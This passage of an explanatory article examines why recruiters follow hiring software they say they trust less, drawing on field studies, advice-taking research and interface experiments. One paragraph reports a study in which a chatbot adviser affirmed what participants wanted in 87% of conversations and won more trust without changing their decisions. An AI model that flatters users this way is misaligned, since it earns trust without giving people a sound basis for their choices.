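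Managers might also have knowingly accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

The main weakness is that the records contain hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow, the records would show an exception that the manager never chose to make. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study also did not randomly assign managers to follow or ignore the test. The researchers warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in complex jobs, and that taking away their discretion could demoralise them.

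The figures here come from a 2017 revision of the working paper *Discretion in Hiring*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2018. The study is about a three-colour rating rather than a ranked list, so the rating didn't help a manager choose between two candidates rated green. Still, the study shows why an employer shouldn't treat frequent overrides as proof that human review is working, since a manager can disagree with the software and be wrong.

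### Searching by hand or starting from a list

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses platform records to examine an earlier stage of the process, when recruiters are still deciding whom to approach. The records come from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which also works as a recruitment agency and employs Kaya. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 candidates chosen by software, which compares the text of each CV with the job advertisement and predicts how well they match.

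Recruiters decide for each vacancy whether to use the list or rely on their own searches. Those who use the list can still search for more candidates afterwards. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 and found that recruiters skipped the list for 21,695 of them, or about 37%.

The platform logs a view when a recruiter sees a candidate's summary in the list or the search results, a click when the recruiter opens the candidate's details, and a contact when the recruiter approaches the candidate about the job. For an average vacancy, recruiters viewed 106 candidates, clicked on 24 and contacted 23.

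Views directly record how many candidates a recruiter gets to, which the decay model of attention can only estimate. Clicks suggest that she looked at a candidate more closely, but not why. She may open the top-ranked CV to look for mistakes or just to confirm a choice she has already made. Contacts are the closest of the three measures to a decision.

The median number of contacts per vacancy was 21, but the median number of clicks was 16. This would be impossible if recruiters always opened a CV before contacting its owner, so for some vacancies they must have contacted people based on the summary alone. That isn't necessarily careless, because the summary includes work experience, education and skills. It also doesn't show deference to the software, because recruiters could do the same with candidates from their own searches.

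Kaya and Bogers compared the gender balance of candidates selected by hand searching, automatic matching and the two combined. For each method, they divided the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men who were selected. A ratio of 1 would mean that women and men had equal chances of selection. If recruiters contacted 8 of every 1,000 women in the database and 10 of every 1,000 men, the ratio would be 0.8.

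| Candidates | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the software's list, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list, in total | 0.85 |
| Contacted from the list itself | 0.79 |
| Contacted from searches after using the list | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the list contacted the most balanced set of candidates, although the list was the least balanced source. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the recommendations improved the searches that followed. The platform hides candidates' names, photos and gender in the search results, so any such effect would have to come from other information or recruiters' guesses.

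The comparison can't establish that influence, because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on a job's sector and how difficult it looked. The two sets of vacancies also seem to have differed from the start. The software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.70 across all vacancies, so its suggestions must have been somewhat less balanced where recruiters skipped the list. Some of the advantage of combining the two methods may therefore come from differences between the jobs.

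### Why gender balance doesn't measure reliance

Suppose the software recommends ten women and ten men for the payroll job. One recruiter contacts all 20. Her colleague ignores the list and contacts ten other women and ten other men. Both contact equal numbers of women and men, although only she followed the list.

It is also unclear why recruiters who used the list contacted a more balanced set of candidates from it, with a ratio of 0.79, than the top of the list would have provided automatically, at 0.71. They might have corrected some of the imbalance through their own choices. They could also have reached 0.79 by simply taking the first few names, if balance kept improving towards the very top of the list. Candidates near the top were already more balanced than the full 100, whose ratio was 0.66.

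Kaya and Bogers don't report how many contacts came from the list, but their ratios allow a rough estimate. The overall ratio is an average of the ratios for the two sources, weighted by how many men recruiters contacted from each. If w is the list's share, then:

0.854 = 0.791w + 0.876(1 − w)

This gives a w of about 0.26, so the list supplied about a quarter of the contacts when recruiters used it. The estimate is approximate because the published ratios are averages over 27 months. If it is about right, recruiters mostly supplemented their own searches with the list rather than simply approving the top 20 names.

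Even the exact share wouldn't measure how much recruiters relied on the list, since they might have found some of the same people by searching. It also wouldn't show whether using the list was a good idea, because Jobindex usually doesn't learn who gets hired. Jobindex does record candidates' replies, but 71% of those contacted didn't respond, about 15% responded positively and about 14% negatively. A positive reply means the candidate liked the suggestion, but the employer might still have rejected them.

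### A balanced list and an unbalanced choice

Recruiters at one of Sweden's largest food retailers started with a balanced list and made it less balanced. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compared traditional and algorithmic recruitment at the company, using its job applications and employment records. The company had hoped the new process would increase diversity, but diversity fell. Bursell and Roumbanis attribute this mainly to how people and the algorithm interacted, not to bias in the algorithm.

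Bursell described the hiring process in the Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, answered questions about mandatory requirements, took a personality test, and sometimes took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well each applicant met the requirements and produced a list of qualified candidates for the hiring managers.

People with non-European-sounding names did no worse on the tests, and the list included them in proportion to their numbers. The managers then rejected them disproportionately when choosing whom to interview, but invited women in proportion to their share of the list.

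Managers choosing from a list can disadvantage a group even if the algorithm treated everyone alike. Suppose 20 of the 100 people on the list have non-European-sounding names and managers choose 30 people to interview. A proportionate choice would include six of the 20. If managers invite only three, they halve these applicants' chances, and an audit of the list alone would not detect it.

The managers acted on the algorithm's approval less often for one group than for others, which resembles selective adherence. They didn't simply adopt the algorithm's judgement, as in the usual form of automation bias. But if the list contained more qualified people than the managers could interview, they had to leave some out, and they could do so without disagreeing with the algorithm about anyone's qualifications.

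Prejudice among the managers can't be the whole explanation, because managers who controlled the whole process produced more diversity than those who received a finished list. The *Nordic Labour Journal* reports that the study didn't identify the reason. Bursell thinks recruiters in the traditional process may create diversity in their own way, even if it isn't the most meritocratic way. For instance, a manager who reads all the applications for a shop job might look for someone who speaks the customers' languages. The manager may have less opportunity to do this if an algorithm first screens applicants by test results.

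The managers didn't defer to the software, but they depended on it because they could choose only among the people it had listed. As at Jobindex, a group's outcome depended on both the list and how people used it.

### What company records leave out

Good logs show which CVs recruiters opened, whom they contacted and whom the employer hired, across thousands of vacancies and without anyone changing their behavior because of an experiment. Personnel files show how long those hires stayed. But logs don't record the choice the recruiter would have made without the list.

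Jobindex nearly has the missing comparison, because its software produced a list even for vacancies where the recruiter skipped it. A researcher could count how many of the recommended people those recruiters contacted anyway. But recruiters skipped the list for particular kinds of job, and only after it had appeared on their screens. A cleaner test would hide the list for randomly chosen vacancies but record what it would have shown.

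Hiding the list would still not show whether the choices it influenced were good, because employers have no performance records for the applicants they rejected. Hoffman and colleagues could check some of the managers' exceptions only because the companies later hired people they had first passed over. Those people may have been better than the applicants who were never hired.

Logs don't record recruiters' beliefs, either. Recruiters may skip the list because they distrust it or because they already know where to find good candidates, and they may contact the top five because they trust the ranking or because they are short of time. Researchers have to ask them why, preferably about the same vacancies that appear in the log. Dell'Acqua asked recruiters whether they had trusted the AI's recommendations but didn't report their answers, and didn't ask how much they would have trusted a person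 giving the same advice.

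## Explanations of following without trusting

Recruiters might follow software even though they trust it less than a person, for several reasons. A little trust may be enough to settle a close choice. Reading more résumés takes time, the ranking may seem to reflect something the recruiter missed, and following it may feel safer than overruling it. The apparent contradiction may also arise partly from comparing measures of trust and behaviour that don't match. All of these explanations could be true of the same recruiter, but they predict different behaviour, so existing results can count for or against each one.

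### A small weight can decide a close choice

The payroll recruiter who rated two applicants at 70 and 69 changed her mind after giving the software's scores a weight of only 0.1. The same arithmetic works for any pair of candidates. Let d be the difference she sees between them, a the difference according to the software, and w the weight she gives the software. Her revised difference is:

(1 − w)d + wa

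She chooses one candidate if this is positive and the other if it is negative. Now suppose that, over many pairs, d follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. A small s means that most pairs look close to her. Without the software, she would pick its favourite half the time. With it, the favourite wins with probability:

Φ(wa / ((1 − w)s))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal probability, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets.

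People give advice some weight even when they have reason to doubt it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that participants moved on average 39% of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. The average was 0.48 when the description of the adviser suggested good advice and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. Correcting for possible publication bias lowers these two figures to 0.41 and 0.29.

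The table shows how often the software's favourite would win if a were 2. It illustrates the formula and is not fitted to data from recruiters.

| Weight given to the software | Close candidates (s = 0.5) | Less close candidates (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.32 | 97% | 68% |
| 0.48 | Over 99% | 82% |

When candidates are close, recruiters follow a poorly regarded adviser nearly as often as a respected one. The difference is easier to see when recruiters have stronger preferences of their own.

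This fits the contrast between the Americans who followed biased software when choosing among equal candidates and the Joint Research Centre's professionals, who mostly ignored it. In the formula, the professionals' 55% agreement corresponds to a weight of about 0.11 if a equals s. But for closeness alone to explain the Americans' 90% at the same weight, a would have to be about ten times s, even if we treat their choice between two groups as a choice between two people. That is conceivable with deliberately equal résumés, but the Americans probably also gave the software more weight.

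The French experiment fits this formula less well. With a constant weight, right advice should help about as much as wrong advice hurts. The software's wrong advice reduced the share of recruiters choosing the better candidate from 64% to 45%, so its right advice should have raised that share to about 81%. The totals that Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux report imply only about 68%, if the two software groups were of similar size. The formula also does not explain why the less trusted adviser should have received the larger weight.

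The average weight people give to advice can also hide what individuals do. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 advice studies. Participants most often compromised between their own estimate and the advice, but they frequently rejected the advice outright and sometimes adopted it completely. In some studies, they rejected it more often than they compromised.

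Suppose a recruiter ignores the software in 80% of cases and adopts its choice in the other 20%. Her average weight on the software is 0.2, as in the first row of the table, but she picks its top-ranked candidate 60% of the time, however close the candidates are. An experiment that varied only the closeness of the candidates could therefore distinguish recruiters who give every score a little weight from those who occasionally adopt the software's choice.

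Anchoring might explain why a score can influence recruiters who distrust it. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 before they estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although participants had no reason to think the number was informative.

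Because of anchoring, it matters whether a recruiter sees the software's score before or after forming her own opinion. Participants in most advice experiments make their own estimate first, but recruitment software often shows its score first. Suppose the recruiter would rate an applicant at 60 on her own, the software gives 80, and she moves 40% of the way from whichever number comes first towards the other. She ends at 68 if she starts with her own rating and at 72 if she starts with the software's. Seeing the software's score first raises its effective weight from 0.4 to 0.6 without any change in her trust.

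In the French study, only the software gave a number, so anchoring could have strengthened its influence. But anchoring would also have strengthened the influence of correct advice, which had little effect. The American participants saw only ticks and crosses, so a numerical anchor can't explain why they followed the software.

### Each further résumé costs time

A recruiter may also follow a ranked list because she stops reading. Suppose one more résumé takes two minutes, and finding someone better than her current favourite is worth 60 minutes of her time. Reading another résumé is worthwhile only if:

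chance of improvement × 60 > 2

She should stop once the chance falls below 1 in 30.

In a randomly ordered list, the chance that the next applicant is the best so far is 1/(n + 1) after n résumés. It falls below 1 in 30 after 30 résumés. Now suppose the recruiter believes that the software's ranking contains some information, and that each place down the list cuts the chance of an improvement by a further 10%. The chance becomes:

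0.9ⁿ / (n + 1)

This falls below 1 in 30 after only ten résumés. Since the chance keeps falling, no later résumé would be worth her time either.

The difference is larger for a shortlist. If the recruiter wants five people, and replacing any of them with someone better is still worth 60 minutes, she would read 150 résumés in random order but only 20 from the sorted list. Her belief about each place is modest, but its effect compounds as she goes down the list. She could honestly say that she trusts a colleague's judgement more and still leave 150 of the 170 payroll applicants unread.

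Results from experiments on list position partly fit this explanation. Participants chose less often from the bottom half of the list when they had to click to open each profile, which meant reading took more effort. But the stopping point in the example doesn't depend on the list's length, so participants should have chosen from the bottom half much less often in a list of 20 than in a list of ten, and the difference was only slight. The AI label had no detectable effect, which fits the rule if participants assumed that an unlabelled list was sorted too, but doesn't confirm that they did.

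The effort of opening résumés can't explain the French or American results, because those participants had only two or five candidates and saw information about all of them. They could still have read it carelessly. Economists study this possibility with models of rational inattention, in which people decide how much attention to pay by weighing the effort against the value of a better decision.

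Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, apply such a model to people who receive predictions from a machine. In the simplest case, a correct decision about an applicant is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and λ is the price of attention. The formula that Boyacı and colleagues take from Matějka and McKay's 2015 work implies that reading the application is worthwhile only if the prior chance that the applicant is suitable lies between these limits:

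1 / (1 + e^(1/λ)) and 1 / (1 + e^(−1/λ))

If λ is 0.5, the limits are 12% and 88%. The recruiter rejects anyone below the lower limit and accepts anyone above the upper one, in both cases without reading. If time pressure doubles λ to 1, the limits become 27% and 73%, so she decides more cases from the score alone, even though she trusts it no more than before.

In this model, a low score can make a recruiter pay less or more attention to an applicant. Suppose λ is 1 and the average applicant for a selective job has a 40% chance of being suitable. The recruiter reads an average applicant's application, but if a low score reduces the chance to 10%, she rejects the applicant unread. At a warehouse that hires almost everyone, the average applicant might have a 90% chance of being suitable, so she accepts average applicants unread, but she reads the application if a low score reduces the chance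 to 60%.

In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016) found this pattern with names instead of scores. They sent fictitious applications in two countries and tracked how much information the recipients looked at. Employers put less effort into inspecting résumés with names from negatively stereotyped minorities, while landlords looked up more information about minority applicants. In the 2014 working paper, unemployment also reduced employers' effort. Bartoš and colleagues attribute the difference between employers and landlords to how selective each market is, since employers look for the few applicants worth pursuing and landlords look for the few they should avoid.

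The study shows that a signal can change how closely employers read applications, but not that an algorithm's score has this effect. If scores work like names, recruiters filling selective jobs would likely skip low-scoring applicants, as managers in the ICO's case study did with applicants marked red. Recruiters who hire almost everyone would likely check low-scoring applicants most carefully.

In a model of rational inattention by Boyacı and colleagues, a machine's help can lead people to put in more effort rather than less, particularly when they are short of time. In the model, the machine's information is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and using it takes no mental effort. The information always makes decisions more accurate overall, though it can increase some kinds of error, such as accepting unsuitable candidates. Dell'Acqua's recruiters may be an example of the extra effort, since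 those with the weaker software took longer than those without any.

The model doesn't explain why wrong advice misled the French recruiters so often while right advice hardly helped them. They may have misjudged the software's reliability, but the model assumes they had accurate information about it.

### The software may have noticed something

A recruiter who disagrees with software may wonder what it detected that she missed. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux offer this as an alternative explanation to automation bias.

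If this explanation is right, people should follow software more when they are unsure of their own answer and can't tell how the software reached its result. Research on advice supports the part about uncertainty. Bailey and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight on subjective or uncertain questions than on questions with one correct answer, as long as the description of the adviser didn't suggest that the advice would be good or bad.

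The French recruiters also had little experience with such software, and only 5% used it regularly. Those who had used it before trusted its recommendations slightly less. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that unfamiliar users may not have realised how opaque these systems are. Recruiters who were more confident in their own evaluation also seemed less likely to follow the wrong advice, though this result was borderline. But the recruiters who rated their own judgement above the software's, yet followed the software more, should have been the least likely to assume that it had detected something they had missed.

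The form of the advice may have mattered partly because recruiters who see only a matching rate can imagine a good reason for it, whereas an expert's remarks or a grade for each characteristic leave them less to imagine.

But reasons may matter less than this account implies. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that a chatbot's advice influenced people even when it came without reasons. Researchers could show recruiters the same score, but tell one group that the software used only the résumé and another that it also used interview notes. If recruiters follow the score because they think it reflects something they missed, the second group should follow it more.

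### Following is easier to defend than overruling

Some recruiters may follow software they think is wrong because a mistake would then be easier to explain. Suppose a recruiter thinks her own favourite has a 55% chance of being the better hire and the software's favourite has a 45% chance. She expects 10 units of blame for a bad hire she chose against the software's advice, but only seven for a bad hire it recommended. The units are invented, but they show how the incentive works:

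expected blame for overruling = 0.45 × 10 = 4.5

expected blame for following = 0.55 × 7 = 3.85

The recruiter minimises her expected blame by choosing the higher-ranked candidate, even though she thinks that candidate is worse. Asking her to state her trust more honestly would not change her choice, because she has already accounted for her low opinion of the software.

Following the list may not protect the recruiter from blame as she expects. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed high-profile accidents involving complex automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that in Elish's analogy the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology. If the recruiter's blame for following bad advice rose from seven units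 to nine, following would bring her 4.95 units of blame on average, and overruling the software would become the safer choice.

Employers can see when they have hired the wrong person, but rejecting a good applicant leaves no visible sign of the mistake. Recruiters who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to follow the software's recommendations and little reason to check its low scores.

The effect of accountability on automation bias may depend on what people feel accountable for. Wilkins, in a thesis on people's interactions with automation, cites earlier findings that accountability can reduce some biases and improve performance. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found no significant effect when they made airline pilots accountable in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did better,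 but this comparison was made after the experiment and may reflect other differences between the pilots. Recruiters have a reason to check the software if they feel responsible for finding good people, but a reason to defer to it if they feel responsible for following company procedure.

Some volunteers in the Joint Research Centre's study were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines, which fits this explanation. Most participants in the resume-screening experiments, however, chose among fictional candidates and had no manager who might blame them, so fear of blame can't explain why they followed the software. It could still increase compliance at work beyond what these experiments measured.

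Requiring recruiters to use software might also increase both their distrust and their compliance. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux cite an interview study in which people expressed more aversion to such systems when their use was mandatory than when it was voluntary. That study recorded only attitudes, so it doesn't show whether those people followed the software.

### Measures of trust and reliance that don't match

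Some of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing relative trust with absolute compliance. A recruiter who trusts software slightly less than a colleague has no reason to ignore it. Her following it in most cases would be surprising only if she had said it was usually wrong.

In the French study, among recruiters who saw wrong advice from the software, each extra point of trust in that advice multiplied the odds of following it by about 1.3, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. If the estimate is right, the 0.44-point trust gap between the software and the expert should change the share of people who follow the advice by only about three percentage points. Other differences between the advisers could easily have a larger effect.

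Another mismatch occurs when researchers compare general attitudes with a single choice. Someone may dislike hiring software in general but find one recommendation convincing. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) summarises earlier findings that how much people discount advice depends on their knowledge, their uncertainty, the adviser's perceived expertise and the stakes. A general questionnaire does not control for any of these factors. In the French study, recruiters' general willingness to trust automation strongly predicted their stated trust in the particular recommendation. That stated trust did not reliably predict their choices, and general willingness to trust was also less closely related to choices than to stated trust.

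People can also trust an adviser more without being more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another person, and others received no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (by 0.92 standard deviations). But average donations were about £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

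The advisers' behaviour may explain this. When they suggested an amount, the chatbot and the human advisers both averaged about £36. The chatbot also affirmed what participants wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Agreeing with people may make them trust an adviser without giving them a reason to change their minds. Only 64% of those advised by a person believed they had been talking to one, which is a weakness of the experiment, but the main results were the same among those who did.

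When recruitment studies ask about trust after the task, the answers may depend on whether the software agreed with the recruiter. A recruiter may call the software trustworthy because it recommended her favourite, even though it had no effect on her choice. Another may rate it lower because it recommended someone else, despite having moved some way towards its recommendation. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking about trust before they show the recommendation, and then measuring how much the recommendation changes each recruiter's choice.

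Better measurement can't fully resolve the puzzle, because of the two advisers in the French study, the one participants trusted more influenced them less. That result needs another explanation, or a replication to check that it holds.

### When following a less trusted adviser is reasonable

A less trusted adviser can still be worth following. If a recruiter's errors are unrelated to the adviser's, and neither tends to score too high or too low, the most accurate weight for the advice is:

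own error² / (own error² + adviser's error²)

Suppose a recruiter's error, meaning the standard deviation of her mistakes, is 10 points and the software's is 15. The best weight for her to give the software is 100 / (100 + 225), or about 0.31, and combining the two judgments this way reduces her error to about 8.3 points. If a colleague's error is 8 points, his advice deserves a weight of 0.61. She should trust him more than the software, but still give the software nearly a third of the weight when he isn't available.

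*Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, explains that people often use too little advice, even from advisers at least as accurate as themselves. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze describe earlier work in which averaging two estimates usually worked better than trying to pick the better one. A recruiter has to choose between candidates, but she can first average her score for each one with the software's.

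The calculation changes if the recruiter and the software make the same mistakes. They usually read the same résumé, so an applicant who exaggerates may mislead both. In the example, if their errors had a correlation of two-thirds, the best weight for the software would be zero. Its agreement would make her more confident but no more accurate. A reference check or a work sample could be more useful than a better ranking, because its errors would have different causes.

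Following a ranked list is a mistake when the recruiter gives it more weight than its accuracy justifies, or ignores relevant information the software lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Snyder and colleagues, who found that people relied on algorithms when the algorithms were better on average and when people had to decide quickly. Better average performance is a reason to prefer the algorithm's judgement. A deadline can justify checking its scores less, but doesn't make them more accurate.

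Whether stopping early is reasonable also depends on how good the ranking is. The recruiter who stopped after ten résumés believed the next one had about a 3% chance of being better than any of them. If the ranking were no better than a random order, the chance would be 1 in 11, or about 9%, and she should have kept reading. She is unlikely to find this out, because the evidence is in the résumés she didn't open. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* describes research by de Véricourt and Gurkan on a similar problem, in which the conditions of a supervisor's work can prevent them from learning whether a machine makes better decisions.

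The recruiter's calculation also leaves out the applicants' interests. She valued a better candidate at 60 minutes of her own time, but the job may be worth far more than that to the person she would have found. If she valued a better candidate at ten hours, she would read 24 résumés from the sorted list rather than ten, and still leave 146 of the 170 unread.

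## Tests of warnings, assigned responsibility and changed interfaces

An employer that wants recruiters to check a ranking more carefully can warn them that the software makes mistakes, or remind them that it only advises and that they are responsible for the decision. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested both messages in *Check the box!*. Their dashboard, two vacancies and sample of 93 people, mostly students, match those that Malin and colleagues describe, so the two papers almost certainly analyse the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

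In that experiment, participants picked five of ten applicants for each job using software with planted errors. They could click from the opening screen to an overview of each applicant's background, then to detailed pages on education, abilities and personality, and then to a transcript of the applicant's chatbot conversation. For each job, the software overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister".

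The experiment had a 3 × 2 design, with three sets of instructions and two versions of the opening screen. All participants read a basic description of the dashboard, and 28 of them read nothing else. Another 33 also read that similar systems had made errors and that they had to check all the relevant information before deciding. The remaining 32 read instead that the dashboard "is a decision support system and does not make the final decision", which is how decision aids are usually described. They also read that they had to verify the software's assessment, were responsible for the selection, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. These instructions cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

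### What the instructions changed

Kupfer and colleagues recorded the time participants spent, their clicks and the pages they opened. The table shows some of the averages. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with basic information.

| | Basic information | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
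| Chatbot transcript pages opened, second job | 1.2 | 2.3* | 1.8 |
| Seconds on applicants' overviews, first job | 234 | 121 | 207 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26* | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more in some places, but only four of the 18 measures of checking differed significantly. Three of those four were for the chatbot transcripts, which didn't contain the planted errors. The paper describes a tendency towards more checking on every measure, but the warned group spent less time on applicants' overviews in both tasks. Warned participants also thought they had made better decisions, although they did not choose significantly more of the right applicants.

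The statement about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or decision quality. Yet people who read it agreed more strongly that they had checked the software because they felt responsible (3.5 out of 5, versus 2.6 in the basic group). An employer that relied on a questionnaire would conclude that the message had worked.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that everyone in a laboratory may already feel judged, so a reminder would make little difference. They also cite earlier findings that people do better when they are responsible for how they reach a decision, but not when they are responsible only for its outcome. Those findings explain this experiment's result less well, because the instructions told participants to expect questions about their reasoning.

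Such messages may still help. Participants in every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, leaving little room to improve. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an average effect smaller than half a correct choice. People who opened more pages tended to choose better, with correlations of up to 0.49, but more careful people may have done both.

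On the opening screen, some participants saw a single matching percentage for each applicant, while others saw separate five-point ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single percentage spent less time on this screen (106 seconds compared with 181 for the first job), probably because they had less to read. They did no less checking elsewhere and chose about as many of the right applicants. The paper's advice to improve decisions by showing data in a less aggregated form therefore goes beyond its results.

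*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people may stop noticing repeated disclaimers, or take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Kupfer's team recommends regular reminders, but recruiters may stop noticing those too. Reminders about bias don't necessarily change reliance. In the American hiring experiment, taking an implicit association test first did not significantly change how closely people followed the AI.

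Real consequences for accuracy may reduce reliance on AI more than warnings or reminders do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments outside hiring in which participants could decline to answer. In one experiment, they declined 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%, but the paper concludes from several studies that payment also made people more likely to override the AI. A recruiter who is reminded of her responsibility but measured only on how fast she fills vacancies has no such incentive.

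### Less reliance and better reliance

Overriding advice more often is an improvement only if people override wrong advice more often than right advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets from outside hiring, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. It contradicted the person's own judgement in about a third of cases, and in those cases people accepted 34% of the right advice and rejected 80% of the wrong advice.

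The first row of the table shows these rates as numbers of cases, out of the 34 disagreements that would occur in 100 decisions. The other two rows are invented examples of what a remedy might do.

| | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 7 | 14 | 3 | 10 | 17 |
| Less reliance | 3 | 18 | 1 | 12 | 15 |
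| Better reliance | 10 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 22 |

Both hypothetical remedies reduce the number of times people accept wrong advice from three to one. But the remedy in the middle row just makes people suspicious of all advice, so they gain two correct decisions and lose four. A researcher who tested only wrong advice would miss this loss and call both remedies a success.

The same reasoning gives a formula for judging any remedy. Let p be the share of cases in which the software is right, r the change in people's accuracy in those cases, and w the change in their accuracy when the software is wrong. Then:

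overall change in accuracy = pr + (1 − p)w

When software is usually right, even a small loss on right advice can cancel a large gain on wrong advice.

### Judging candidates before seeing the ranking

A recruiter who rates the applicants before seeing the software's scores can't anchor on them. She also notices when the software disagrees with her, which gives her a reason to look again. Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, meaning interruptions that make people think when they make a decision. Clinicians used them earlier, as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

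The best-known test with AI, *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), did not involve hiring. Online participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants either decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The analysis covered 199 people, most of whom tried two designs.

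| | No AI | Shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance when they chose which ingredient to replace, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. When the choice of replacement was also counted, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

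Overall accuracy hardly changed. If 75% of the questions had right advice, the table implies that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67% for the choice of ingredient. The formula then gives:

0.75 × (−5) + 0.25 × 19 = 1 percentage point

The remedy mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that judging first works better than waiting half a minute.

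Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice and pick the wrong ingredient, though trust didn't reliably predict how much they relied on it for the full decision. When the advice was wrong, people also tended to do worse with the designs they preferred. An employer that chose software based on what recruiters liked could therefore end up with the version that misleads them most. On the full decision, participants who enjoy mental effort gained more from the forcing designs. Their share of correct answers when the advice was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, was not significant.

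Kupfer and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment on hiring in which people who saw a ranking before they assessed the applicants were less satisfied with their choices than people who saw it afterwards. The software always ranked the applicants correctly, and nearly everyone chose well by the final rounds, so the experiment couldn't show whether judging first helps people catch ranking errors.

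A stricter method never shows the AI's advice to the people making the judgements. In Berger's version, one person and the AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers calculated the method's accuracy by combining judgements that people had already made without AI. By this calculation, it was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

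It achieved this without making people better at catching errors. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% among people who received advice in the usual way. The method increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but still performed better overall because the AI was usually right.

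The extra accuracy would take an employer more time. Someone would have to assess all 170 payroll applicants without the ranking, and in the datasets between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. The method also depends on people being able to do the task unaided. People working alone were right only 51% of the time when they judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the method did worse than some forms of explained advice. Hiring could have the same problem, since it is often hard to predict who will do well.

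### Explaining the score

Explanations should help recruiters spot mistakes by showing what a score depends on, but they can also make a score more persuasive even when it is wrong.

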